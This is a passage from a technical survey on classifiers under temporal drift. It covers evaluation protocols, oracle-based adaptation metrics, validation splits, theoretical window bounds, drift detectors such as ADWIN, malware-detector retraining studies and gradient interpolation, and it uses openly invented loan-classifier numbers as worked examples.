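Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark built from dated real-world data, define two protocols for testing on later periods. *Eval-Fix* uses a single cut-off date. The developer trains on everything up to that date and tests on each later period. If F is the set of later periods and R_t is the score in period t, then

Avg = (1/|F|) × Σ_{t in F} R_t

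Worst = min_{t in F} R_t

*Eval-Stream* moves the cut-off forward one period at a time and tests each model on the next K periods. If R_{i,j} is the score in period j of the model with cut-off i, and C is the number of cut-offs, then

Avg_stream = 1/(C × K) × Σ_i Σ_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}

Worst_stream = (1/C) × Σ_i min_{i<j≤i+K} R_{i,j}

The accuracies below, in percent, are invented for the bank's loan classifier. When the training and test years are the same, accuracy is measured on held-out loans from that year.

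| Trained up to | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| Year 2 | | 93 | 90 | 78 | 81 |
| Year 3 | | | 94 | 84 | 86 |
| Year 4 | | | | 86 | 88 |
| Year 5 | | | | | 90 |

Results under Eval-Fix depend on the cut-off date. With a cut-off after year 2, the test scores are 90, 78 and 81, so the average (Avg) is 83 and the lowest score (Worst) is 78. With a cut-off after year 3, Avg would be 85 and Worst would be 84.

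Under Eval-Stream with K = 2, the possible cut-offs are years 1, 2 and 3, since year 4 has only one later year. The scores for the two years after each cut-off are 88 and 84, 90 and 78, and 84 and 86, which gives an Avg_stream of 85. Worst_stream is the average of the lower score in each pair (84, 78 and 84), which is 82. Because it is an average, it can hide a single very bad year.

Eval-Fix suits a bank that will leave its model in place for several years, and Eval-Stream suits one that retrains every year. Yao and colleagues use Eval-Fix as their main protocol because training only one model is simpler and quicker. Eval-Stream may also put methods that fit a trend at a disadvantage, because they have very little history to learn from at the earliest cut-offs.

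Nasery and colleagues test only once, on the period right after the training data, so Avg and Worst are the same number. If that period is unusual, it can determine which method scores best.

### Separating stale models from difficult periods

The control described earlier, a second model trained on the later period, can also be applied to this table. The model trained up to year 2 scores 93% in year 2 and 78% in year 4, a loss of 15 points. The model trained up to year 4 scores 86% in year 4, so about 7 of the 15 points are due to the difficulty of that year and 8 to the age of the older model.

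Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, build this comparison into a set of metrics. Let A(t,τ) be the accuracy in period τ of a model trained in period t. They divide it by the accuracy of the same kind of model trained in period τ itself, which they call the oracle:

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ)

If the older model beats the oracle, they set the ratio to 1. Their *temporal adaptation score* makes the same comparison over the next n periods:

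TAS_t = Σ_{k=1}^{n} A(t,t+k) / Σ_{k=1}^{n} A(t+k,t+k)

The bank's model trained up to year 2 has an average future accuracy of 83%, and the oracles average 90%, so the model's score is 92%.

The *stability horizon* is the number of periods for which a model keeps at least a share δ of the oracle's accuracy:

SH_δ(t) = max{ h ≥ 0 : g(t,t+h) ≥ δ }

With δ = 0.9, the bank's year 1 model has a stability horizon of one year, because its ratio is 0.95 in year 2 and 0.89 in year 3, and then falls further.

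Iovine and colleagues applied the adaptation score to the Yearbook collection of school portraits. For one model around 1970, accuracy was 99% on portraits from the training period and 77% on later ones, but its adaptation score was about 90%. They conclude that accuracy fell mostly because the later portraits were harder to classify. A score of 90% implies that the oracles averaged about 86%, so about 13 of the 22 points lost came from difficulty and 9 from the model being out of date.

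The adaptation score compares each method with its own oracle, so a method that learns every period poorly can still score well. In tests by Iovine and colleagues on satellite images from different years, the highest score, 80.1%, went to Synaptic Intelligence, a method that discourages changes to parameters that were important for earlier data. Simple fine-tuning scored 75.9% but was slightly more accurate on future years, at 27.1% against 26.8%. Future accuracy is more useful for choosing a model, and the adaptation score is more useful for deciding whether retraining would help.

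Their last metric, the *drift horizon*, estimates when a change in accuracy becomes noticeable. For each later period, it takes the gap between the model's accuracy then and its accuracy in the training period, and subtracts a small tolerance ε. It adds up the results, never letting the total fall below zero, and the horizon is the number of periods until the total passes a threshold λ:

S_0 = 0, and S_h = max( 0, S_{h−1} + |A(t,t+h) − A(t,t)| − ε )

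DH_t = min{ h : S_h > λ }

This metric does not use the oracle, so it cannot distinguish a stale model from a difficult period. It also counts improvements as drift. On the satellite images, all six methods had average drift horizons of between 6.0 and 6.7 years, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit on adaptation. But they could follow each model for at most six years, and recorded a 7 whenever the model did not pass the threshold in that time. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten values are 7s, so the average mostly reflects the six-year limit.

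All these metrics need labels from the later periods, so a developer can compute them only in hindsight.

### Choosing settings without seeing the future

Developers also have to choose *hyperparameters*, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of a network or the number of passes over the data. Methods that model time add more. Gradient interpolation, for example, has a setting for how far in time the model extrapolates during training, which Nasery and colleagues chose separately for each task.

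The standard approach is to hold out some labelled data as a *validation set* and keep the settings that do best on it. The validation set has to come from the past, since the developer has no labels from the future. Choosing settings by their score on the test period would make the results look better than they would be in practice. For this reason, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) sets its detector's decision threshold on data from before the test period and does not adjust it afterwards.

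There are several ways to take a validation set from past data. Yao and colleagues hold out a random 10% of each training period, or 20% for hospital records. A random holdout favours settings that work well on the training years. Holding out the most recent data seems more sensible, because it imitates predicting future data. Pendlebury and colleagues do this to choose how much malware to include in the training data, training on eight months and validating on the next four.

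Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that holding out the most recent training data for validation can give worse results than holding out data at random. They used the eight TabReD data sets, which include loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. They always tested on the latest data and changed only how they split the earlier data between training and validation. Random validation improved the results of 11 models by 2.17% on average. Improvement here means the relative increase in AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) for classification, and the relative decrease in error for regression.

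Cai and Ye identify two causes. Suppose a bank trains a model on years 1 to 3, validates it on year 4 and uses it in year 5. The bank never trains the model on year 4, the most relevant year of data it has. They call this delay *training lag*. The bank also picks settings that work one year after the training data ends, but it will use the model two years after. They call this mismatch *validation bias*.

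Controlled comparisons with three models measured the two effects separately: MLP-PLR, a neural network that first re-expresses each numerical input; ModernNCA, which predicts from similar training examples; and TabM, which averages several networks. Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the validation and test data unchanged, improved results by 1.62% on average. ModernNCA improved most, by 2.19%, probably because it uses the training examples directly when it predicts. Reducing validation bias, with the training and test data unchanged, improved results by 0.59%.

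The effect of training lag varies widely across data sets, so a developer can't count on the average gain. Errors in house-price predictions fell by 5% to 14%, depending on the model, and predictions of which shoppers would redeem an offer improved by about 3%. On five of the other six data sets, the change was under half a percent, and weather predictions got slightly worse.

Cai and Ye propose training on the newest data and validating on older data, with a similar time interval between training and validation as between training and testing. In their controlled comparison, moving the validation set to the other side of the training data made results 0.91% worse, but removing the lag improved them by 1.62%. Overall, their split improved on the original by 2.18%, almost exactly as much as random validation did.

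They prefer their split to random validation because it gives more consistent results. The standard deviation of the scores was 16.69% higher with their split than when holding out the newest data, and 153.81% higher with random validation. However, the figure for random validation covers three different splits with 15 runs each, while theirs covers 15 runs on one split, so some of the difference comes from how they measured it. One data set also has a large influence on some averages. The simplest neural network improved by an average of 3.50% with their split, but more than half of that came from the loan default data, where its AUC rose from 0.473, which is worse than guessing (0.5), to 0.551.

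Validating on older data causes another problem for methods that forecast a trend. In the earlier example, the boundary turns by 18 degrees each period, and there are five past periods and a sixth to predict. The table shows the error estimate from each kind of validation. When four periods remain for training, any line between the middle two boundaries is an equally good pooled classifier, so the table uses the midpoint.

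| Classifier | Random validation | Latest period held out | Earliest period held out | Error in the sixth period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 12% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Last training period only | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Extrapolated | 30% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Only holding out the latest period ranks the three correctly. The extrapolated classifier does worst on the earliest period because it is extrapolated forward in time, away from that period. One could run the forecast backwards for validation, but this assumes that drift looks much the same in both directions. The earlier results on web text and court decisions give reason to doubt this, because models did better on older data than on newer data. Holding out the latest period can also mislead, since it would still favour extrapolation if the boundary stopped turning immediately afterwards.

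A developer can also remove the lag by choosing the settings first and then retraining on all the past data, as Pendlebury et al. and Yao et al. do. This is harder when the validation set also determines when to stop training, because the final run has no held-out data to check against. The developer might then have to reuse the number of passes from the first run.

Cai and Ye also found that the networks were losing information about time. In home-insurance data, they saw a long-term trend as well as yearly and weekly cycles. In a network's internal representation of the same data, they could see little more than a faint difference between weekdays and weekends. They therefore gave the models the date as an extra input, in the form of waves:

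sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, …

where t is the time and T is the length of a day, week, month or year. A small trainable layer combines the waves, and an optional extra input, the standardised date, represents a steady trend. This *time embedding* improved three models by 0.54% on average: 1.31% for a plain neural network, 0.30% for ModernNCA and 0.01% for MLP-PLR. Giving the models the date as a single number made them 0.05% worse, and splitting it into year, month, day and so on made them 0.39% worse. In these experiments, how the developer divided the data mattered more than whether the model knew the date.

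### The common test sets

Papers on temporal domain generalisation often use the same seven small data sets. The table follows Bai and colleagues' description of them.

| Data set | What the model predicts | Periods | Test period | Source of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating 2-Moons | Which of two crescents a point belongs to | 10, with 200 points each | The 10th | Experimenters turn the points 18° per period |
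| Rotated MNIST | Which digit an image contains | 5, with 1,000 images each | The 5th | Experimenters turn the images 15° per period |
| Online News Popularity | How widely readers share an article from the website Mashable | 6, over two years | The 6th | Changes in what readers share |
| Shuttle | The state of a space shuttle in flight | 8 | The latest times | Changes during flight |
| Elec2 | Whether electricity demand is above the last day's average | 30, of two weeks each | The 30th | Changes in demand, including seasonal ones |
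| House prices | The price of a house | 7, from 2013 to 2019 | 2019 | Changes in the housing market |
| Appliances | The energy use of appliances in one building | 9, of half a month each | The 9th | Changes in use over four and a half months |

Only Rotating 2-Moons and Rotated MNIST have a drift built in by the experimenter. The data rotates by the same angle in the same direction every period, and the test period continues the pattern exactly. Because the right answer is known, these two datasets can be used to test whether a method can extrapolate at all, but they cannot show how often real data changes so regularly.

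The real data sets are short compared with the cycles they may contain. Elec2 covers about 14 months, so it includes only one earlier example of the time of year used for the test fortnight. Appliances covers less than half a year, so a model trained on it cannot distinguish seasonal changes from permanent ones. Rubachev and colleagues list a version of the electricity data among data sets with leakage, but Bai and colleagues split it by time, so their models are not trained on future data. Rubachev and colleagues also consider Online News Popularity a poor test of models for tabular data, because most of its inputs summarize the text of articles, which a language model could use directly.

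All seven have only one test period in this design. *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization* (2025) still uses it for the rotating points and digits. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) uses 20 periods for each, training on the first 15 and testing on the last 5, which shows whether a forecast still holds several steps ahead.

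## Retraining on recent data: how far back to look and when to update

The most common remedy for a stale classifier is to retrain it on newer data. The developer has to decide how far back the data should go and how often to retrain.

### The length of the window

Suppose labelled examples arrive one at a time, and the developer trains on the latest r of them. If r is small, the resulting classifier depends heavily on which examples happened to arrive. This sampling error shrinks roughly as c/√r, where c is larger for more flexible classifiers.

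If r is large, many of the examples are out of date. Let Δ be the most that the distribution can change from one example to the next. An example in the window is about r/2 steps old on average, so the data in the window can differ from the present by up to Δr/2. This can make the chosen classifier look better than it is by Δr/2 and make the best available classifier look worse by the same amount. Drift can therefore cost up to Δr, and the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best classifier of the same kind, is at most

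c/√r + Δr

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives −c/(2r^{3/2}) + Δ = 0, so the best window is

r* = (c/2Δ)^{2/3}

At this length the sampling term is exactly twice the drift term, and the total is 3(c/2)^{2/3} Δ^{1/3}, or about 1.9 c^{2/3} Δ^{1/3}. With c = 1 and Δ = 0.0005, the best window is 100 examples:

| Window (r) | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
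| 50 | 0.141 | 0.025 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.500 | 0.53 |

A window half or twice the ideal length raises the error by only about two percentage points, but one that is ten times too long more than triples it. Keeping more old data does not help. The lowest error a bank can guarantee is 0.15, whether it has a hundred past loans or a million.

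Slower drift per example does help. If Δ falls to an eighth, the best window grows to 400 examples and the error halves to 0.075. A bank with eight times as many customers gets this benefit in the same economy, because eight times as many loans arrive while the distribution moves the same distance. Its 400 loans also cover half as much time as the smaller bank's 100.

### The classical bound

Learning theorists usually measure the flexibility of a set of classifiers by its VC dimension, ν, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, ν is 3. The constant c grows as √ν, so the error above is proportional to (νΔ)^{1/3}.

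*On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) gives bounds on how much drift an algorithm can tolerate. An algorithm can stay within ε of the best classifier's error if the distribution changes by no more than about ε³/(ν log(1/ε)) per example. No algorithm can guarantee this if the change may exceed the order of ε³/ν. Setting Δ = ε³/ν and solving for ε gives (νΔ)^{1/3} again, so the simple window is about as good as any method can be in the worst case. Long later removed the logarithm from the upper bound.

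Drift in the inputs alone is easier to handle. Barve and Long showed that when the correct rule stays fixed and the labels contain no errors, an algorithm can tolerate a change of about ε²/(ν log(1/ε)) per example. For a target error of ε = 0.1, that is ten times as much drift.

These bounds are too loose to predict the error of a large neural network. With Δ = 0.0005, νΔ reaches 1 when ν is 2,000, and the bound then allows any error. The bounds are more useful for showing how the best window changes with the speed of drift and the flexibility of the model.

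### Counting only the drift that matters

The early bounds measured Δ by the L1 distance, which adds up the difference in probability over every possible example and has a maximum of 2. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replaced it with a quantity called *discrepancy*:

disc(P, Q) = max over h in H of | error of h under P − error of h under Q |

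Here H is the set of classifiers the developer might choose. The discrepancy is the largest change in error for any classifier in H when the distribution moves from P to Q. If no classifier in H gets noticeably better or worse, the drift is harmless to this developer, however large it is by other measures.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example with points spread evenly over two tall rectangles. Both rectangles run from −1 to 1 horizontally. One extends from −1 up to R, and the other from 1 down to −R. As R grows, they overlap less and less, and the L1 distance

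2(R − 1)/(R + 1)

approaches its maximum of 2. But if every classifier in H is a threshold on the horizontal coordinate, the discrepancy is zero, because the horizontal positions have the same distribution in both rectangles. Similarly, if a bank's classifier uses only income, a complete change in the ages of its applicants does no harm as long as incomes, and the link between income and default, stay the same.

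The discrepancy is at most the L1 distance times the largest possible loss, so a bound that uses the discrepancy is at least as tight as one that uses the L1 distance. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's bound has the same form as the derivation above, with one extra Δ because they predict the next example's distribution rather than the current one.

Discrepancy is also easier to estimate than the L1 distance, which no one can measure accurately from a reasonable number of examples. The definition above requires labelled data from both periods. If the correct rule is in H, a related version that compares how often pairs of classifiers disagree needs only unlabelled inputs. In temporal domain generalisation, the developer doesn't have even unlabelled inputs from the target period.

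If the discrepancy between each past period and the target is known, a developer can weight the periods accordingly instead of using a fixed cutoff. Mohri and Muñoz Medina train a sequence of classifiers as the data arrive and average them, giving less weight to those from periods that differ more from the target. In a small synthetic test, this did better than averaging all the classifiers equally or averaging only the last 100. But they used the true discrepancies, which a developer would not have.

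### Finding the window without knowing the drift

The formula for r* requires Δ, and developers rarely know it. With only one example from each moment, they can't estimate it directly either. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solved this by comparing windows of different lengths. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a window of r = 1, the latest example.
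2. Calculate the discrepancy between the latest r examples and the latest 2r.
3. If it is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is an upper bound on the sampling error with r examples, double r and return to step 2.
4. If it is larger, or if fewer than 2r examples exist, stop and train on the latest r.

Doubling the window from r to 2r lowers the sampling error by a known proportion and raises the drift error by at most the discrepancy between the two windows. If that discrepancy is small, the longer window is at least as good. If it is large, at least one of the latest 2r distributions must differ from the present one by more than S(r), so any longer window would include substantial drift.

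Suppose a bank's lending environment changed suddenly 300 loans ago. The windows of 1, 2, 4, ..., 256 loans contain only loans made since the change. The window of 512 also contains 212 loans from before it, and if these differ enough from the newer ones, the algorithm stops at 256. If the change was too small to pass the threshold, the algorithm continues to 512, but including the older loans then does little harm.

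For yes-or-no classifiers, the developer can calculate the discrepancy with an ordinary training run. She takes the latest 2r examples, reverses the labels of the newer half and finds the classifier in H with the lowest error, e, on all 2r. The discrepancy is ½ − e, provided that H also contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. If nothing has changed, any rule that fits the older half well fits the reversed half equally badly, so e is about ½ and the discrepancy is about zero. If the correct labels have all switched, one rule can fit both halves, and the discrepancy reaches ½.

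With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error of the resulting classifier is at most a constant times

min over r ≤ T of [ √(ν/r) + D_r + √( log(log(r+1)/δ) / r ) ]

where T is the number of past examples and D_r is the largest discrepancy between the present distribution and any of the latest r. The last term is the price of not knowing the drift, and it is small because a double logarithm grows extremely slowly. The algorithm therefore does about as well as a developer who knew the drift in advance. The constant is large, though: the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21. The result shows how the error scales, and one shouldn't read it as an estimate for a particular data set.

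The algorithm can also do much better than a window based on a known Δ. If there is no drift, its window very probably keeps doubling until it covers more than half of the data, whereas a developer who assumed some drift would have kept only a fixed number of recent examples. Mazzetto and Upfal also construct a case in which the correct rule keeps switching between slightly different versions. Each step changes the distribution by Δ, but every past distribution is within Δ of the present one. In Webb and colleagues' terms, this drift has a long path but a small magnitude. The classical window guarantees an error of order Δ^{1/3}, while the adaptive one guarantees about Δ plus a sampling error that vanishes with more data. With Δ = 0.001 and enough data, these are roughly 0.1 and 0.001.

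Finding the classifier with the lowest error is computationally hard for many sets of classifiers. Mazzetto and Upfal show that an approximation with guaranteed accuracy is enough. If the estimate of the discrepancy is within a factor α of the truth, the bound gets worse by at most α². Ordinary neural network training has no such guarantee. The window must also be continuous, so a shop can't use the algorithm to train on this December and last December without the months in between.

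The bound S(r) is another weak point, since it assumes the worst case. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) estimates the sampling error from the data for a simpler task, learning how often each of many outcomes occurs. An online shop might sell 10,000 products but make most of its sales from 100 of them. The sampling error then depends mainly on those 100, and a shorter window is enough. The new algorithm also handles products that appear or disappear, which the earlier one could not, but it does not yet extend to classifiers.

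### Detecting that the error has risen

A developer who already has a classifier in use may prefer to leave it alone until something goes wrong. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a simple method that monitors the classifier's error rate. After each prediction, the detector receives the true label and updates p_i, the share of errors among the i predictions so far, and its standard deviation

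s_i = √( p_i (1 − p_i) / i )

It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. Then it applies two thresholds:

- *Warning*, when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min. The detector starts to save new examples.
- *Drift*, when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min. The developer discards the old classifier and trains a new one on the examples saved since the warning.

If the error falls again before it reaches the drift threshold, the detector treats the warning as a false alarm.

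Suppose a bank's classifier misclassifies 10% of its first 1,000 loans, and its error rate then jumps to 20%. If the errors are evenly spaced, the detector gives a warning about 106 loans after the jump and signals drift after about 239. The new classifier would train on the roughly 130 loans in between. The detector is slower after a longer stable period because it averages over the classifier's whole history. With 10,000 earlier loans instead of 1,000, it would need about 640 loans after the jump to signal drift.

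Gama and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of learner on eight artificial data sets. In most of these, the correct labels reverse at each change, which makes old data harmful. With the method, the neural network and the decision tree both had lower final error on all eight data sets. On one of them, the neural network's error fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. The perceptron, a linear classifier, improved on four and got slightly worse on three.

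They also used a longer version of the electricity data, with 45,312 half-hour periods from 1996 to 1998, where the task was to predict price movements. They compared the detector's choice of training data with two simple choices and with the best window that an exhaustive search found using the test labels.

| Test period | All past data | Last year | Since detected drift | Best window in hindsight |
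|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | 18.7% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Last week | 23.5% | 24.7% | 19.9% | 19.0% |

The detector chose about the last 11 weeks in both cases. The result for the last day is weak evidence, because a day has only 48 half-hours and the difference between 12.5% and 10.4% is a single prediction. Over the week's 336 predictions, the detector's window led to about 12 fewer errors than training on all the data, though one week is still limited evidence.

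Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a detector called ADWIN that adjusts its own memory. It keeps a list of the classifier's recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. After each new result, it does the following:

1. Consider every way of cutting the list into an older part with n_0 results and a newer part with n_1.
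2. Compare the average error in the two parts.
3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold for any cut, drop the oldest results and check again.
4. When no cut shows a significant difference, keep the list and wait for the next result.

In its simplest form, the threshold is

√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with n = n_0 + n_1 and 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

where δ limits the rate of false alarms. The list grows while the error is stable and shrinks after a change, so the developer doesn't have to guess in advance how fast the data will drift. A drop in its length can serve as the signal to retrain, and the results that remain show which examples are recent enough to use. To save memory, a second version, ADWIN2, stores summaries in place of the individual results.

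ADWIN has proven limits on both false alarms and missed changes. Gama and colleagues' thresholds correspond to confidence levels for a single check, but their detector checks after every example, so false alarms can accumulate. The stronger guarantee makes ADWIN slower at first. In the loan example with 1,000 earlier loans and δ = 0.05, ADWIN's simple threshold would need about 1,600 loans at the new error rate, compared with 239 for Gama and colleagues' detector. With 10,000 earlier loans, ADWIN would need about 730, because a longer stable history gives it a more precise average to compare against. Practical versions use a less cautious threshold.

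### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

The alternative to a detector is a fixed schedule. Suppose that each new case adds g to the error rate of an ageing classifier, and that retraining costs as much as q mistakes. If the developer retrains every K cases, ageing adds gK/2 to the error rate on average and retraining costs q/K per case. The sum is lowest at

K* = √(2q/g)

If g is 0.0002 and retraining costs as much as 100 mistakes, the developer should retrain every 1,000 cases. If drift is four times as fast, the developer should retrain twice as often.

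When drift is this steady, a detector mostly just delays retraining, since the developer already knows that the classifier is getting worse. A detector is more useful when long quiet periods alternate with sudden changes. Retraining on a schedule would waste effort in the quiet periods, and after a sudden change it could leave a bad classifier in use for most of the time until the next scheduled update.

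Malware is a good field for comparing the two approaches because malware writers change their programs to avoid detection, and Pendlebury and colleagues had already shown how badly fixed malware detectors can do on later apps. But drift detectors that monitor errors are poorly suited to it. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) points out that these detectors need the true labels immediately, and that analysts often take a long time to determine whether a program is malicious. Much of the research therefore looks for changes in the programs themselves.

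In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared scheduled and triggered retraining. They used 23,190 Android programs from the five largest malware families in the KronoDroid dataset. Each classifier had to distinguish one family, whose programs changed over time, from a fixed sample of another. They sorted the changing family by date and split it into batches of 50, using the first 30 programs in each batch for training and the next 20 for testing. Across 20 pairs of families and four kinds of classifier, they compared three policies: training once on the first batch, retraining on every batch, and retraining only when a detector signalled drift.

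They tried three detectors:

- A *one-class support vector machine* draws a boundary around most of the programs in a batch. If the ratio of programs outside to programs inside changes by more than a threshold in a later batch, it signals drift.
- A *clustering* detector groups the programs in each pair of neighbouring batches and measures how cleanly the groups separate. It signals drift when this measure changes sharply from one pair to the next.
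- *Maximum mean discrepancy* is a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The detector applies it to each batch and the one before.

The table shows the average results over the 20 pairs for the most accurate classifier, a small neural network. The detector settings are a compromise between saving effort and keeping accuracy.

| When to retrain | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
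|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Signal from one-class boundary | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Signal from clustering | 94.8% | About 58% |
| Signal from maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | About 69% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |

With the one-class boundary, the developer would skip about two thirds of the retraining and lose 1.8 points of accuracy. Mishra and Stamp had earlier found a similar trade-off using clustering on the same collection. According to Kalný and colleagues, the clustering method required training about 40% fewer models and stayed within 0.5% of the accuracy of periodic retraining.

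Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested only the two extremes, not a slower fixed schedule. Avoiding 65% of the retraining means retraining on about one batch in three, which a developer could do without a detector. If retraining on every third batch also reached about 95%, the detector's timing would add very little. The results therefore show that frequent retraining was often unnecessary, but not that the detectors picked the right times.

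The accuracies are also higher than a developer could expect. Each retrained classifier is tested on programs from the same batch as its training programs, so it hardly has to predict the future. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also chose each classifier's settings by its score on the test programs, because the batches were too small for a separate validation set. They describe the results as an upper limit and argue that the policies remain comparable because they tuned all the classifiers in the same way. But the classifier that is never retrained kept settings suited only to the first batch, while the periodically retrained one was tuned again for every batch, which probably exaggerates the benefit of retraining.

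The detectors also need labels. Each batch they monitor contains programs from a single family, so somebody must have sorted the programs first. In real use, a developer would have to sort them using the classifier's own predictions, which become less reliable as the family changes.

### Does a change in the rules predict a loss of accuracy?

A detector that reacts to any change in the inputs may signal drift when the classifier is still working well. Kalný and colleagues instead tracked changes in the rules a classifier learns. For each two-month window, they trained a small decision tree on Windows programs from the six largest families in EMBER2024, a malware data set, and converted it into if-then rules. They then measured how much the role of each input in the rules had changed since the previous window, and tested whether this predicted the change in accuracy in the next window.

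Their best measure compared how important each input was in consecutive sets of rules. When the trees had to tell one family from another, the measure's rank correlation with the next change in accuracy averaged 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For individual families it ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. Transcendent, an established method that rejects programs unlike the training data, averaged 0.23, although it did better for some pairs of families.

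The signal was much weaker in the more common task of telling malware from harmless programs. The best average correlation was only 0.22 in size, and the direction varied between malware families. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. Kalný and colleagues suggest that the stable features of harmless programs make changes in the malware harder to detect. With shorter, two-week windows, the best average was only 0.11, which they take as evidence that drift in these families builds up slowly.

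Even the correlation of 0.42 may be too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of measures, tasks and windows, and each correlation is based on a small number of windows. Kalný and colleagues did not test whether retraining in response to this signal would have improved accuracy. A developer could use the signal as one reason to inspect a classifier, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when to retrain.

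### What retraining needs, and its unavoidable lag

Retraining requires fresh labels, and the wait for them can matter more than how often the model is retrained. A bank that retrains every night still learns nothing about this year's borrowers until some of them have had time to default. Retraining also requires enough labels, and few are available just after a sudden change. The small malware classifiers above take very little computation to retrain, but a large model can take too much to retrain often. Incremental fine-tuning reduces the computation needed.

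Retraining only the final classifier may also leave earlier stages of the system out of date. In work on Android malware described by Kalný and colleagues, Ceschin and colleagues updated both the classifier and the step that selects and prepares its inputs. This raised F1 by 22% on one data set and 9% on another, compared with retraining the classifier alone.

None of this removes the gap between the training data and the cases to come. The window bound shows its effect. If the developer will use the classifier h steps after the latest labelled example, the examples in the window are on average h + (r − 1)/2 steps older than the target, and the drift term becomes

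Δ(r − 1 + 2h)

The term 2hΔ doesn't depend on r, so no choice of window can reduce it. In the earlier example, with Δ = 0.0005 and a window of 100, using the classifier 100 steps ahead raises the limit on the error from 0.15 to about 0.25. Delayed labels increase h in the same way as a longer horizon.

The earlier example of the turning boundary shows the same lag without any sampling error. A classifier trained on unlimited data from the latest period is still wrong on 10% of cases in the next. If labels arrive one period late, the classifier is two periods (36 degrees) behind and wrong on 20% of cases. Retraining every period keeps the error from growing but doesn't eliminate it.

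The lower bounds described earlier do not rule out doing better here. They apply to the worst case within a limit on drift, where changes can reverse without warning, but this boundary always turns in the same direction. Mazzetto and Upfal mention a 1997 paper by Freund and Mansour that improved on the general results when drift is rapid and its direction is constant. To gain in the same way, a developer must assume something about the direction of the drift as well as its maximum speed.

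## Making the prediction a function of time

A retrained classifier lags behind steady drift because it gives the same output for the same input, whatever the date. The simplest remedy is to add the date to the inputs, so that the model computes F(x, t) instead of F(x). A bank that has trained such a model on data from years 1 to 5 can set t = 6 to get predictions for the coming year.

### Time as an input

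How much the date helps depends on the model. In a linear classifier, adding the date t makes the score w·x + at + b. On any given date, the new term changes everyone's score by the same amount, but the weight on income is the same in every year, so the boundary can shift but not rotate. A decision tree can apply a different rule in each range of dates, but it treats all dates after its last split alike, so it classifies next year's cases with the rule it learned from the most recent stretch of data. A neural network with hidden layers can represent almost any dependence on time, but this flexibility creates a different problem.

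Suppose the correct score for one type of borrower was 0.8 in year 1 and 0.7 in year 2. The function

F(t) = 0.9 − 0.1t + c(t − 1)(t − 2)

gives exactly these scores for every value of c, because the last term is zero in both years. In year 3 it gives 0.6 + 2c. With c = 0 the trend continues to 0.6, with c = 0.05 the score stays at 0.7, and with c = 0.4 it jumps to 1.4. The training loss is zero in all three cases, so nothing in it favours one forecast over another. More borrowers per year would not change this. More years would rule out this particular curve, but there is always another one that fits every observed year and goes somewhere else afterwards.

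Nasery and colleagues constructed a data set on which ordinary training picks a curve that fits the past but predicts the future badly. The data set has five yes-or-no features. The first matches the label 60% of the time at time 0, 70% at time 1 and 80% at time 2, and the second always matches 60% of the time. The other three each match 99% of the time at one of the training times and 50% at the other two. The model was a weighted sum of the features, with each weight computed by a small neural network that took the time as its input. It learned to rely on whichever feature was nearly perfect at each time, and reached 99% accuracy on the training data. At time 3, when none of those three features was useful, its accuracy fell to 49.5%. Predicting from the first feature alone would have been 90% accurate.

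### Gradient interpolation

Nasery and colleagues' solution, *gradient interpolation*, keeps the time-dependent network and adds a second term to the loss. The network's output at one moment, together with its rate of change at that moment, should be enough to predict labels a short time before or after. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

F(x, t) ≈ F(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t

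The combined loss for an example with label y at time t is

ℓ(y, F(x, t)) + λ · max over δ in (−Δ, Δ) of ℓ( y, F(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t )

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss of the straight-line prediction from the worst nearby moment, and λ sets how much it counts. Training starts with an ordinary pass over all the periods. Then, for each batch of examples from the last few periods (usually two), the algorithm does the following:

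1. Start from some offset δ and change it by gradient ascent, so that the straight-line prediction gets worse. Stop at the limits −Δ and Δ.
2. Calculate the combined loss with that offset.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the combined loss.

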